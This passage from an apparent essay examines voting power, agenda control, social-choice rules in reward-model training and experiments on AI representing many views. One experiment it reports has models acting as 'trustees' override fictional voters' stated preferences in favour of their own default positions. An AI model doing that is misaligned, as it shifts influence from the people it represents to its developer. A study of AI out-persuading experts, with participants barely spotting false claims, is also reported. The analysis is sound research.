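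| 75% | 60 / 30 / 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The outputs are identical in every row. Raising the threshold from a half to two-thirds gives the shopkeepers as much power as a group three times their size, and raising it to three-quarters leaves them with none.

In the advisory case, an official reads the outputs and then decides. She is in effect a fourth voter whose vote alone settles the outcome, so her power is 1 and everyone else's is 0. In practice she may follow the largest group nine times out of ten. This gives the tenants real leverage while she keeps doing so, but they have no assurance that she will.

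The sociologist James Coleman argued in 1971 for separating the power to prevent action from the power to initiate it. Under the 75% rule, no proposal passes without both tenants and homeowners, so either group can block any proposal. But of the six possible votes in which a proposal fails, the tenants could have made it pass by switching sides in only two. Homeowners who want the district left alone can therefore keep it that way, but tenants who want a new rent cap can't pass one without the homeowners' support.

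Coleman also criticised the Shapley-Shubik index, the best-known rival to Penrose's approach. The index treats a vote as a contest for a fixed prize that the winners divide, and estimates each voter's expected share. Under the two-thirds rule, the shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Coleman objected that most votes have no prize to divide. A rezoning, for example, either goes ahead or does not, and the result applies to everyone in the district. Because the shares always add up to 1, they also don't show changes that affect all voters equally. Felsenthal and Machover compare majority rule with unanimity for three equal voters. Each voter's share is 1/3 under both rules, but the Penrose-Banzhaf measure falls from 1/2 under majority rule to 1/4 under unanimity, because a single voter's support is less likely to change the outcome when everyone must agree.

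### Luxembourg's vote in 1958

From 1958, Luxembourg had a vote but no voting power in the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes, so Luxembourg could change the result only if the other supporters had exactly 11. The other five countries all had even numbers of votes, so no combination of them could total 11.

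Felsenthal and Machover count the 64 ways in which the six countries could vote. France is on the winning side in 42 of them, Belgium in 38 and Luxembourg in 32, exactly half. This gives them powers of 5/16, 3/16 and 0. The investor should have paid up to £312,500 for France's vote, £187,500 for Belgium's and nothing for Luxembourg's. Yet Luxembourg's share of the votes, about 6%, looked generous because it was far larger than its share of the Community's population.

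*Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) shows that this textbook account needs qualifying. Twelve votes were enough only when the Council acted on a proposal from the European Commission, the Community's executive. In other weighted votes, at least four of the six states also had to agree. If France, Germany and Italy voted yes and Belgium and the Netherlands voted no, the proposal had its 12 votes but only three states, and Luxembourg could supply the fourth. This is the only one of the 32 possible combinations of the other five states' votes in which Luxembourg's vote decided the outcome, so its power was 1/32.

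Luxembourg may also have gained power by voting with Belgium and the Netherlands. The three countries had an economic union and a long record of cooperation, so the paper models them as a bloc that decides its position by internal majority and casts its five votes together. Luxembourg decides the bloc's position when the other two disagree, which is half the time. The bloc decides the Council's vote when exactly two of the three large countries are in favour, which happens in three of the eight combinations of their votes. Luxembourg's power is therefore 1/2 × 3/8 = 3/16, the same as that of Belgium and the Netherlands. The paper assumes this bloc based on the countries' history, not a record of their votes. Still, the calculation supports Farrell and Han's claim that organising can give a small group power that its numbers alone do not.

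### Who chooses the options

All of these figures describe leverage over a proposal that has already reached a vote. The political scientist Robert Dahl studied power in New Haven by tracing who got their way in actual decisions. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in 1962 that this method misses a second face of power, which people exercise by keeping issues from reaching a decision. Dahl later made control of the agenda one of his criteria for a democratic process.

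In the three-group example, the tenants have a power of 1 under simple majority, but the planning office can still largely determine the outcome if it writes the ballot. Suppose the tenants rank four possible plans in this order: capped rents, no change, the blocks as drawn, luxury towers. The office wants the blocks as drawn, so it offers a choice between those and luxury towers. The tenants vote for the blocks and win, as they win every vote. The office could get any plan except the tenants' last choice in the same way, by pairing it with one they like less.

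The tenants can rank the four plans in 24 ways, but this ballot lists only two of the plans, so there are only two possible results, depending on which of those two the tenants rank higher. Capped rents are not on the ballot, so the result would be the same if the tenants went from wanting them most to wanting them least. To get capped rents, the tenants would need a say over what goes on the ballot as well as a majority.

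When no group has a majority, the order of the votes can decide the result. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 ballots, shown here with the housing plans as options.

| Number of residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | As drawn | Capped rents | No change |
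| 4 | As drawn | No change | Capped rents |
| 9 | Capped rents | No change | As drawn |
| 4 | No change | As drawn | Capped rents |
| 2 | No change | Capped rents | As drawn |

Residents prefer the blocks as drawn to capped rents by 12 to 11, capped rents to no change by 13 to 10, and no change to the blocks as drawn by 15 to 8, so the majority preference is circular. If a chair holds a vote between two options and then a second vote between the winner and the third, whichever option she saves for the second vote will win.

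Agenda control is harder to identify in practice. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) criticises Bachrach and Baratz for failing to separate issues that someone covertly keeps off the agenda from issues that never arise because of a general bias in how a community works. Tenants know whom to pressure if a planning officer has a motive for leaving out capped rents, but not if it has never occurred to anyone in the city that rents could be capped.

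### How training rules decide whose preferences count

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers who train a model on conflicting feedback are already combining preferences, usually by a rule they have not stated.

A group's leverage also depends on the voting rule, as the same 23 ballots show. The Borda count gives a plan two points for each first place and one for each second place, so no change wins with 25 points, against 24 for capped rents and 20 for the blocks as drawn. Instant runoff eliminates the plan with the fewest first places and transfers its votes, and the blocks as drawn win. Ranked pairs here breaks the circle by ignoring the narrowest majority, and capped rents win. If the two residents in the last row come to prefer capped rents to no change, only the Borda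 winner changes, to capped rents. If they instead come to prefer the blocks as drawn to capped rents, only the ranked-pairs winner changes, from capped rents to no change. These two residents therefore have leverage under the Borda count and ranked pairs, through different changes of mind, but none under instant runoff, where the blocks as drawn win however they rank the plans.

The usual way of training a reward model turns out to follow the Borda count. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out the proof for an idealised case with unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly chosen rival. Training fits the scores best when, for every answer y,

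Borda(y) = average over rivals z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

where r is the learned score and σ is an S-shaped function that converts a gap between two scores into a predicted win rate. Raising r(y) always raises the right-hand side, so an answer with a higher Borda score must also have a higher learned score.

Many developers first reduce each comparison to the majority's choice and discard the size of the majority. Halpern and colleagues note that this produces a different rule, named after Copeland, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. For the three groups, the difference decides whether homeowners matter. Suppose their rankings of three possible answers are these:

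| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants (60%) | Capped rents | As drawn | No change |
| Homeowners (30%) | No change | As drawn | Capped rents |
| Shopkeepers (10%) | As drawn | Capped rents | No change |

With majority labels, the tenants decide every comparison, so capped rents rank first whatever the others want. With the raw comparisons, capped rents also rank first, with an average win rate of 65% against 55% for the blocks as drawn. But if the homeowners come to prefer the blocks as drawn to no change, the blocks' average rises to 70% and they rank first instead. This is leverage over the model's answers rather than over the council, and the homeowners would lose it if the developer switched from raw comparisons to majority labels, even with the same responses from the same people.

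Developers also choose how strongly training pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers. When raters split 60–40 between two answers, the gap between the answers' scores is ln(60/40), or ln(1.5). Training then multiplies the odds of the favoured answer, relative to the starting model, by 1.5 at a strength of 1 and by 1.5^10, or about 58, at a strength of 10.

The candidate answers that raters compare are also an agenda, and a language model usually writes them. Conitzer and colleagues show how the list of options can change the result, using a group choosing a restaurant, where 52% prefer the Chinese restaurant to the Indian one. If someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, its supporters may split 26–26, and the Indian restaurant wins with 48%. The Borda count has a similar weakness. In the housing example, after the homeowners change their minds,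 the blocks as drawn lead capped rents by 70% to 65%. If someone adds two reworded copies of the capped-rents answer, and raters are indifferent between the versions, the averages fall to 55% for the blocks and 57.5% for capped rents, so capped rents lead although nobody's opinion has changed. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers in crowded regions, but someone still has to decide which answers count as similar.

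Arrow's theorem (1951) helps explain why such effects are hard to avoid. Suppose a rule for ranking three or more options always produces a consistent ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks any two options only by how people compare those two. Arrow proved that one person's preferences then settle every comparison, so nobody else has any leverage. To avoid giving one person this control, designers generally have to let the ranking of two options depend on what else is on the list.

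Unanimity does not guarantee success in training either. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a reward model of limited flexibility can score one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first. The same parameters affect many comparisons at once, so training may get the unanimous one wrong if that fits the others better. The proof does not show how often this happens.

Some wishes never reach the training data. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) study people who care about how a whole set of decisions turns out. For example, a resident might want the city to spread new blocks fairly across all its districts, but she can't say so in a survey that only asks her to choose between two plans for one district. Flanigan and Si prove that such comparisons cannot reveal the wishes that link decisions most strongly, even to a researcher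 who knows they may exist. These wishes fail the counterfactual test at the data stage because the survey answers would be the same without them.

*Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) treats alignment as a decision based on a random sample of pairs, each consisting of one person's opinion on one question. For yes-or-no questions, the sample must grow roughly with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes a little over four times as many pairs. The sample must also be larger when the set of models the developer can choose from is more flexible. But a larger sample cannot help a group whose preferred behaviour lies outside that set. Qiu also judges a decision by the average share of people who agree with it. If the tenants stand alone against the other two groups on every question, siding with the tenants each time gives the best possible average, 60%. The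 homeowners and shopkeepers would then lose every time, even with a representative sample.

Rules that protect against manipulation can also remove leverage. Conitzer and colleagues imagine three raters who honestly score an answer at 3, 6 and 6. If the developer uses the mean, the first rater can lower the result from 5 to 4 by reporting 0. If the developer uses the median, the result is 6 whatever she reports. She can't gain by exaggerating, but a sincere change of mind wouldn't affect the result either. They propose that developers collect rankings from a jury of raters and combine them by an explicit rule before training the reward model. If the developer published the rule, outsiders could then work out whose preferences can change the result.

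### What the measure leaves out

The Penrose-Banzhaf measure treats each bloc as a single voter, so its values depend on which people vote together. Suppose the tenants split into private tenants with 35% of the vote and public-housing tenants with 25%. Under simple majority, the two tenant groups and the homeowners now each have a power of 1/2. The homeowners had none before, and the shopkeepers still have none. An analyst who groups the city's voters differently will get different figures.

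The standard formula also treats every combination of votes as equally likely, which is never true in real politics. If five councillors always divide 5–0 or 4–1, no councillor's vote ever changes the outcome, yet the formula gives each a power of 3/8. Felsenthal and Machover accept that the measure doesn't describe the actual influence of known voters on known issues, but defend it as a way to judge a rule on its own, before anyone knows which issues will come up. That makes it suitable for designing a voting rule for AI governance, but finding out whether tenants have influenced a particular council requires evidence about that council.

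The calculation also leaves out informal influence. Critics of the measure point out that the European Commission wrote the proposals, that the Council and the European Parliament amended them at length, and that ministers usually looked for consensus before voting. Felsenthal and Machover reply that analysts can combine several bodies into one larger decision rule, and that negotiators bargain knowing what would happen in a vote. That reply accounts for formal stages better than for personal standing. When France boycotted the Council in 1965, Luxembourg's prime minister, Pierre Werner, kept the governments talking and proposed a compromise that gave every member an informal veto over matters of vital national interest, even though Luxembourg's formal voting power on Commission proposals was zero.

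Finally, the measure takes the voting rule as given. If a city council grants residents a binding vote under the two-thirds rule, the shopkeepers have a power of 1/4 whether the rule is part of the city's charter or the council can repeal it next month, but their leverage could amount to control only in the first case.

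## Experiments on models trained or prompted to reflect many views

The proofs about training rules show whose preferences could change a model's answers in an idealised case, and experiments can show how large the effects are with real ratings and people. Researchers have varied who rates a model's answers, trained models to match surveys, told them to speak or vote on behalf of particular people, and used them as mediators, commenters and persuaders. Most of the measurements cover only the model's output, which is the fourth link in the chain from wishes to outcome. A few also cover readers' opinions, and only two sets cover real decisions.

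### Changing who supplies the feedback

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a language model's replies to prompts about gender. Each person rated five replies for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. At least two people rated each reply, and their ratings differed in 85% of cases. Men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did.

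The researchers then trained seven models, all small by current standards, on different versions of these ratings. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini scored the models' answers. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. In another test, the researchers kept the same raters and varied how they handled disagreements between raters.

| Rule for handling disagreement | Change in toxicity score after training |
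|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Take the first rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. The difference, 0.084, is more than twice the gap between men's and women's ratings, so a developer would change this score more by switching rules, with the same ratings, than by replacing every male rater with a woman. The developer also chooses the rating scale, and five-point ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.198 for two-point ratings.

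Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. However, averaging also removes disagreement, and it worked almost as well as keeping every rating. Their results therefore also fit a simpler explanation, that majority voting and the unanimous set did worse because they discarded more information. If three raters give a reply 3, 3 and 5, majority voting labels it 3 and ignores the third rater, while the rounded average of 4 takes some account of her. The unanimous set contained only about 15% of the replies, so models trained on it had much less to learn from.

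A lower toxicity score does not show that any group of raters got the answers it wanted. GPT-4o mini scored every model by the same standard. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but if raters with a different idea of toxicity gained influence over a model, that model's score could get worse. The score measures only the model's outputs, not their effects. Developers who let the public write a model's principles, as Anthropic did in Collective Constitutional AI, also have to choose a rule for combining people's proposals.

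### Matching a population's answers

Distributional pluralism depends on survey data, and no city can survey its residents about everything. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) tests whether a model that learns the right proportions of answers to some questions also gets them right for others.

Jo used 1,506 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. On one, 53.8% of respondents called more federal spending on education a top priority, and 34.0% called it important but not a top priority. Jo trained a small Llama model on 70% of the questions to give each answer with a probability equal to the share of respondents who chose it. Jo measured error with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that answers would have to move along the scale for the model's proportions to match people's. On questions that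 the model had not seen in training, the error averaged 0.22 before training and 0.13 after.

Training on one topic helped with another only when people's answers to the two were related, as they are for politics and trust in institutions. Jo also trained the model on answers from *Family Feud*, an American game show in which contestants guess what 100 people said in a survey. For about 20% of new questions, the trained model still produced none of the answers people gave, compared with 30% before training, and it became worse at creative tasks. This workshop paper tested only one model, with a billion parameters, and larger models may do better.

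A model that could predict opinions on new questions would save a planning office money, but it would reduce residents' influence over the output. Suppose a model has learned from tenants' answers about rents and parking, and the office uses it to predict what the tenants think of six-storey blocks. If the tenants change their minds only about the blocks, their answers about rents and parking stay the same, and so does the prediction. Jo measured only the model's answers, but suggests that such a model might forecast the result of a Californian ballot measure with little polling.

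### Speaking and voting on behalf of people

The computer scientists Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson argued in 2025 that models misportray and flatten identity groups when users ask them to answer as a member of one. Models misportray a group because their training text mixes what its members write with what outsiders write about them. They flatten it because training favours the most likely answer over the range of answers members would give. Tests with 3,200 human participants supported both claims, but the four models used are now old.

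Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, reports how varied the answers were from models released in late 2025, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. In each run, a group of five AI agents completed a survey from a real citizens' assembly. Most groups were five copies of the same model. The average distance between two agents' answers was about 6.5, compared with 18.8 between two human participants. In groups that mixed models from different companies, the average was about 9.5.

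The set-up explains some of this sameness, because all five agents received the same instructions and Flechtner set the models to always pick the most likely word. In a smaller pilot, Flechtner sorted real participants into five clusters by their survey answers and gave each agent the outlook of one cluster. The average distance rose to 27.7, well above the human figure. Taking one agent from each cluster spreads a group out by design, but the distance would also be expected to rise if the models were producing caricatures. Flechtner did not check whether the agents described any particular identity group correctly, so it remains unclear how much newer models misrepresent such groups.

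A representative may also depart from people's stated views on purpose. Political theorists call someone who follows her constituents' wishes a delegate, and someone who acts on her own judgment of their interests a trustee. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared the two roles by having four language models vote on policies for 100 fictional Americans. As a delegate, the model predicted how each person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how well each person would fare after a yes and after a no, and chose the option with the higher total. In one version the total was:

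U = α × short-term benefit + (1 − α) × long-term benefit

A lower α gives more weight to the long term. On contested policies, lowering α brought the votes closer to the model's default position, the answer it gave when it wasn't asked to represent a voter. GPT-4o's votes matched its default for 63% of the fictional voters when it acted as a delegate and for 83% when it acted as a long-term trustee. Averaged over the four models, support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. The votes cast on behalf of Republicans and people on low incomes shifted the most.

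Training produces the default position, whether or not the developer intended it, so a trustee model shifts influence from the voter to the developer. The experiment can't show whether trustee models judge better, which is the usual defence of trustees. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%, in line with expert opinion, but the models' defaults also matched expert opinion on every policy where experts agree, so the rise could reflect either good judgment or the default. The voters were fictional and nobody acted on the votes, so this experiment, too, measured only the models' outputs.

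### Building a vote into the model

Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, proposes a system in which a jury votes on each answer before the user sees it. The jurors are reward models, each of which predicts how one person would score an answer. All jurors share a small set of basic reward functions and differ only in the weights they place on them:

R_n = w_n V

Here V is the set of basic functions, w_n is the set of weights for person n, and R_n is that person's predicted score. Suppose one function measures how far an answer favours equality and another how far it favours authority. A person with weights of 1.2 and −0.4 would rank answers that favour equality high and those that favour authority low.

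The system works in stages:

1. The developer learns the basic functions and the first jurors' weights from a large set of comparisons.
2. When a user asks a question, a language model writes several candidate answers.
3. Every juror ranks the candidates, and a voting rule picks the winner.
4. From time to time, new people compare some pairs of answers. The developer works out their weights and adds them to the pool of jurors.

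The last stage costs far less than retraining the whole model, so the jury can keep up with changes in public opinion.

Freedman tested the system on three questions with simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, and chose each part of it:

| Part | Freedman's choice | What the choice can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Basic functions | Six moral dimensions from a psychology questionnaire | Values that none of the six measures |
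| Jury | 30 simulated people, from one century or equally from all three | Anyone outside the pool |
| Candidate answers | Answers that vary along moral dimensions chosen in advance | Answers that the language model didn't write |
| Voting rule | Four rules, with instant runoff as the main one | Preferences that the rule ignores |
| Questions for new jurors | Topics on which values probably differ between centuries | Changes of mind about other topics |

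In everyday use, whoever runs the system would choose the jury, the candidate answers and the voting rule, which Freedman describes as controls that "operators can adjust".

When all the jurors came from one century, the four voting rules favoured the same answer in seven of nine cases. With a mixed jury, they agreed on only one of three questions. On marriage, plurality voting and instant runoff most often picked the 16th-century jury's favourite answer, while the Borda count and Copeland's rule most often picked the 20th-century jury's favourite. The same split occurred on gender equality. An operator could therefore decide which century's favourite won by choosing the voting rule, without changing any ballots. Freedman set the jurors' values by hand, so the test shows that this can happen, but not how often it would happen with real people.

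Freedman also proves a limit on how far the jury can fall behind the public. Suppose the jury consists of everyone recruited in the last ω periods, and the public's values move by at most δ in each period. Outdated opinions then add at most (ω − 1)δ/2 to the distance between the jury's values and the public's. With monthly recruitment and a one-year window, that is 5.5δ. A shorter window reduces this error but leaves fewer jurors, so the jury is more likely to be unrepresentative by chance. The limit applies to the jurors' values but not to the answer they choose, which even a small error can change when two answers are nearly tied.

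Outsiders who have the ballots and the rule for combining them can check whose preferences could change the result, as with the jury of raters that Conitzer and colleagues proposed. The people the jury represents would control the output only if the operator could not replace the jury or the rule at will. A city could prevent such replacement by writing both into a by-law.

### Helping a group agree on a statement

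Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, studied mediation by the Habermas Machine with 5,734 participants. Researchers at Google DeepMind named the system after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. People in small groups wrote short opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then wrote candidate statements for the group, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. A simulated ranked-choice election used these predictions to select the leading statements, which the participants then judged.

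The members ranked the leading statements themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system used the criticisms to produce revised statements, which the members also ranked. Finally, they chose between the first winner and the top-ranked revision. Each question took about 15 minutes.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues found that participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Participants' opinions also moved closer together, which did not happen when people only read one another's opinions. In a later essay, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2025) report that the simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to producing statements that people endorsed. The first statements gave majority and minority views weight in proportion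 to their numbers, but the revised ones gave minority views more than their proportional share. Participants did not choose this extra weight, though it may be a welcome protection for minorities.

Participants had real influence over the group's statement through their opinions, criticisms and rankings. The measurements covered the statement and its readers' own views, but nothing beyond those.

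Flechtner questions whether the participants deliberated at all. People may approve of a statement because they reasoned their way to common ground, or because the model found wording that everyone could accept. Flechtner proposes to tell these apart with the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists developed for citizens' assemblies. It compares how similar two people's reasons are with how similar their policy preferences are:

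DRI = 1 − 2 × average gap between the two similarities

If two residents' reasons correlate at 0.8 and their rankings of the housing plans at 0.3, the gap is 0.5 and the index is 0. If both correlations are 0.8, the index is 1. Two residents can also score 1 while disagreeing, if their rankings are as opposed as their reasons.

Flechtner applied the index to groups made up only of AI agents, in 1,980 runs on 12 topics. The agents' discussions scored 2.94 out of 4 for qualities such as respect and justification, close to the 2.98 for a human deliberative poll. But even with detailed instructions on how to deliberate, the agents' index rose by only 0.029, compared with 0.099 in human assemblies. The confidence interval for the agents' gain included zero. Their index rose most on a local question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, and fell on ethically contested topics such as begging in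 Uppsala, Sweden.

These results are a good reason not to replace the members of a citizens' assembly with models. They are weaker evidence about the Habermas Machine, where people write the opinions and choose between the statements. Flechtner considers the machine's results open to both explanations, not wrong, and suggests measuring the index in the participants.

### Commenting on federal regulations

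When a US federal agency proposes a regulation, it generally has to invite public comments and respond to the significant ones. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026. It then asked five language models how the agencies should change their proposals in 558 cases, and compared the models' suggestions with the public's.

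Without special prompting, only 18–30% of the models' claims matched a claim a human commenter had made about the same proposal. When a model and a person addressed the same point, most models agreed least often with labour unions. GPT-4o mini agreed with government commenters 68% of the time and with unions 38% of the time. GPT-5's agreement rates were more even, at 68% for industry and 61% for unions. About three-quarters of the unions' claims concerned safety, compared with 6% of the models' claims. The models also seldom opposed a proposal. Only 5% of GPT-5 mini's claims expressed opposition, compared with 30% of people's.

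When the researchers told the models to write as particular kinds of commenter, such as a company or a union, the models covered more of the points that people had raised, mostly because they wrote more. The gap in agreement with unions remained. Spangher and colleagues add that other human commenters also agree with unions less than with any other group, but the models agree with unions even less than those commenters do. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, and newer models may do better.

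At least seven federal agencies report using AI to help analyse comments. If an agency used one of these models to predict objections to a rule, it might underestimate opposition and overlook the unions' concerns about safety. The benchmark does not measure whether this would happen, since no agency acted on the models' suggestions.

The dataset does, however, record what agencies did with public comments. The researchers found that agencies had taken wording directly from 10.8% of the comments matched to modified provisions and 26% of those matched to newly added ones. Agencies adopted the wording of 74% of the comments they said they agreed with, but only 2.6% of those they disagreed with. Human checkers confirmed 80% of a sample of the cases that an AI had labelled as direct adoption.

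The figures cover only provisions that agencies changed or added, so they don't show that one comment in ten changes a rule. In the rules that the researchers could compare, agencies kept about 80,000 provisions unchanged and modified about 12,000. An agency might also have planned a change before it read the comment that asked for it. The figures therefore make it likely that commenters have some leverage, but they don't pass the counterfactual test.

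The law supports whatever leverage commenters have, because courts can overturn a rule that an agency has failed to explain. An agency has no duty to respond to an AI imitation of a union's views, even an accurate one, unless someone submits it as a comment.

### Changing opinions to change decisions

A model could also affect decisions indirectly, by changing the opinions of people who vote or hold office. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested the first step, whether AI can change people's opinions, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The researchers, several of them from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed the policy by text with a human or AI persuader, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted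 with an AI about something unrelated.

Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points relative to the control group. The AI models beat them by a further 4.6 points. Coaching only narrowed this gap. The gap disappeared when the researchers restricted a model to human typing speed and message length, which cut the number of factual claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could barely tell which persuaders were giving them false information.

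The fourth experiment measured a real decision, although each participant made it alone. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Relative to the control group, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21p, while professional fundraisers raised it by 7p.

Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. If a campaign for the rezoning persuaded a tenth of the city's voters to have such a conversation, with the same effects, average agreement across all voters would be about 1.3 points higher at first and 0.2 points higher several months later. That might decide a close referendum held the same week, but it would make little difference to a council vote the following year. The researchers also paid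 people to take part in these conversations, which typically lasted 14 minutes, and campaigns would struggle to get voters to spend that long without payment.

The people who instructed the models had the leverage in these experiments. The researchers chose the position each persuader argued for, and if they had chosen the opposite one, opinions would presumably have moved the other way. Those instructions would not have changed if the people whose views went into the training data had wanted something different. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every campaign can use the same models, suppliers also have leverage because they decide which positions their models will argue for.

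The tenants' association could use the same method. Hackenburg and colleagues expect that cheap AI persuasion could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals. But the association would gain by directing a model to argue its case, and none of the four experiments tested whether an Overton-pluralistic answer, which would present the tenants' view alongside the homeowners' and shopkeepers', shifts opinion in the tenants' favour. The supplier could also refuse to let its model argue for rent caps, so the tenants would have leverage over public opinion but not control.

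## Evidence from legislatures, citizens' assemblies and studies of fairness

In most of the experiments on models, nobody had to act on what the model wrote. But councils and legislatures spend money and pass laws, so political scientists can check whether decisions change when a group gains seats, and whether policy follows the group's opinions or only happens to agree with them.

### Women at the head of Indian village councils

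In the early 1990s, a constitutional amendment required India's states to give village councils more power over spending. It also reserved a third of council seats, and a third of council head posts, for women. Each council covers about 10,000 people in several villages. It looks after wells, roads and public buildings, decides who receives certain welfare payments, and can in principle divide most of its money as it likes.

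West Bengal at first reserved council seats for women, but not headships. *Women as Policy Makers* (Chattopadhyay and Duflo, 2004) reports that after the 1993 election, women made up 36% of councillors but headed only 196 of the state's 3,324 councils. People considered the reform a disappointment because only the head had effective power. In 1998 the state began to reserve headships for women as well.

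The head's power comes from her role outside council votes. Councils decide by majority and the head has no veto, so she would have no more power than any other councillor on the Penrose-Banzhaf measure. But she is the only member with a full-time appointment, and she holds the office hours at which villagers bring requests and complaints. The council also presents a budget to a public meeting twice a year.

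Officials chose which headships to reserve by listing the councils in each district by an old administrative number and taking every third one, which made the choice effectively random. Without this randomness, a comparison would prove little, because places that elect women may have voters who already want different policies.

Chattopadhyay and Duflo surveyed 161 councils in Birbhum, a district of West Bengal, and 100 hamlets in Udaipur, a poorer and drier district of Rajasthan. They inferred what women and men wanted from the formal requests each group had brought to the council in the previous six months. Women in both districts asked for drinking water more often than men did, since women usually fetch it. The researchers then counted what the councils had built or repaired over about two years.

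| District | Measure | Headship reserved for a woman | Headship not reserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birbhum | Drinking-water facilities built or repaired, per village | 23.8 | 14.7 |
| Birbhum | Villages with roads in good condition | 41% | 23% |
| Birbhum | Councils with an informal school | 67% | 82% |
| Udaipur | Drinking-water facilities built or repaired, per hamlet | 7.3 | 4.7 |
| Udaipur | Hamlets with roads in good condition | 90% | 98% |

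The figures for roads are the most persuasive because the results in Birbhum and Udaipur point in opposite directions. In Birbhum, where women do most of the paid work on roads, roads made up 31% of women's requests for public works and 25% of men's. In Udaipur, where men often travel to find work and women rarely go far, roads made up 13% of women's requests and 23% of men's. Roads were better under women heads in Birbhum and worse under them in Udaipur. If women were simply more energetic in office, or generally favored roads, roads should have been better under women heads in both districts. The pattern did not hold for irrigation in Birbhum. Men there asked for it far more often than women did, so councils with women heads were expected to build less of it, but they built about as much as the others.

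Chattopadhyay and Duflo explain the effect with a model in which policy can fall anywhere on a line from 0 to 1, and women tend to want something nearer to 0 than men do. The council's policy is a compromise:

policy = w × (head's preference) + (1 − w) × (local elite's preference)

The weight w stands for how much the head can impose her own choice, so who holds the office matters more when w is higher. Suppose the elite want 0.8, a male candidate wants 0.7 and a female candidate wants 0.2. If w is 0.5, the outcome is 0.75 under him and 0.5 under her. If w is 0.1, the outcomes are 0.79 and 0.74, and if w is 0, the outcome is 0.8 under either candidate.

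The model also implies that a reserved post can help the whole electorate. Suppose the median voter in the example wants 0.5. The man's own preference is closer to 0.5 than the woman's, but the elite pull his policy further from the median and pull hers towards it. But reserving a weak post may achieve nothing. A woman whose ideal is 0 can shift policy by at most w × 0.8, which is 0.4 when w is 0.5 and 0.08 when w is 0.1. If the burden of campaigning, in money or in her neighbours' disapproval, outweighs that shift, she will not stand.

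Chattopadhyay and Duflo compared villages in the same district whose women had made different requests, and found that women heads followed the requests of a particular village's women no more closely than men heads did. Women heads invested in water because they wanted it themselves, for much the same reasons as other women. In Pettit's terms, this was indicative representation, by women who also held an office with money to spend. It also fits what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Mansbridge's selection model, in which people get what they want by choosing someone who already wants it, rather than by watching her and threatening to punish her.

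The women of the district therefore gained from having someone like them in office, but the study contains no evidence that the women of any one village could direct her. Women voters also could not count on keeping a head who served them well. The reservation moves to a different third of the councils at each election, and in the Rajasthan sample none of the women who had first won reserved headships won again once men could run for their posts. Women elsewhere in the district gained a reserved post in turn, because the constitution required the reservation and local leaders could not cancel it.

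Many people had suspected that women heads would only be a front for their husbands. In Birbhum, 43% of the women in reserved posts said their spouse helped them, against 13% of heads in other councils. The women were also poorer, less educated and less experienced than the men. To test whether such differences explained the women's choices, Chattopadhyay and Duflo repeated the comparison in three narrower samples: councils where the previous head could not stand again, so the men were also new to the post; councils due to be reserved at the next election, so the men also had little prospect of another term; and posts reserved for disadvantaged castes and tribes, where men and women came from similar economic backgrounds. The link between women's requests and the council's investments was 1.63 on their standardised scale in the full sample, and 1.63, 1.63 and 1.54 in the three narrower ones.

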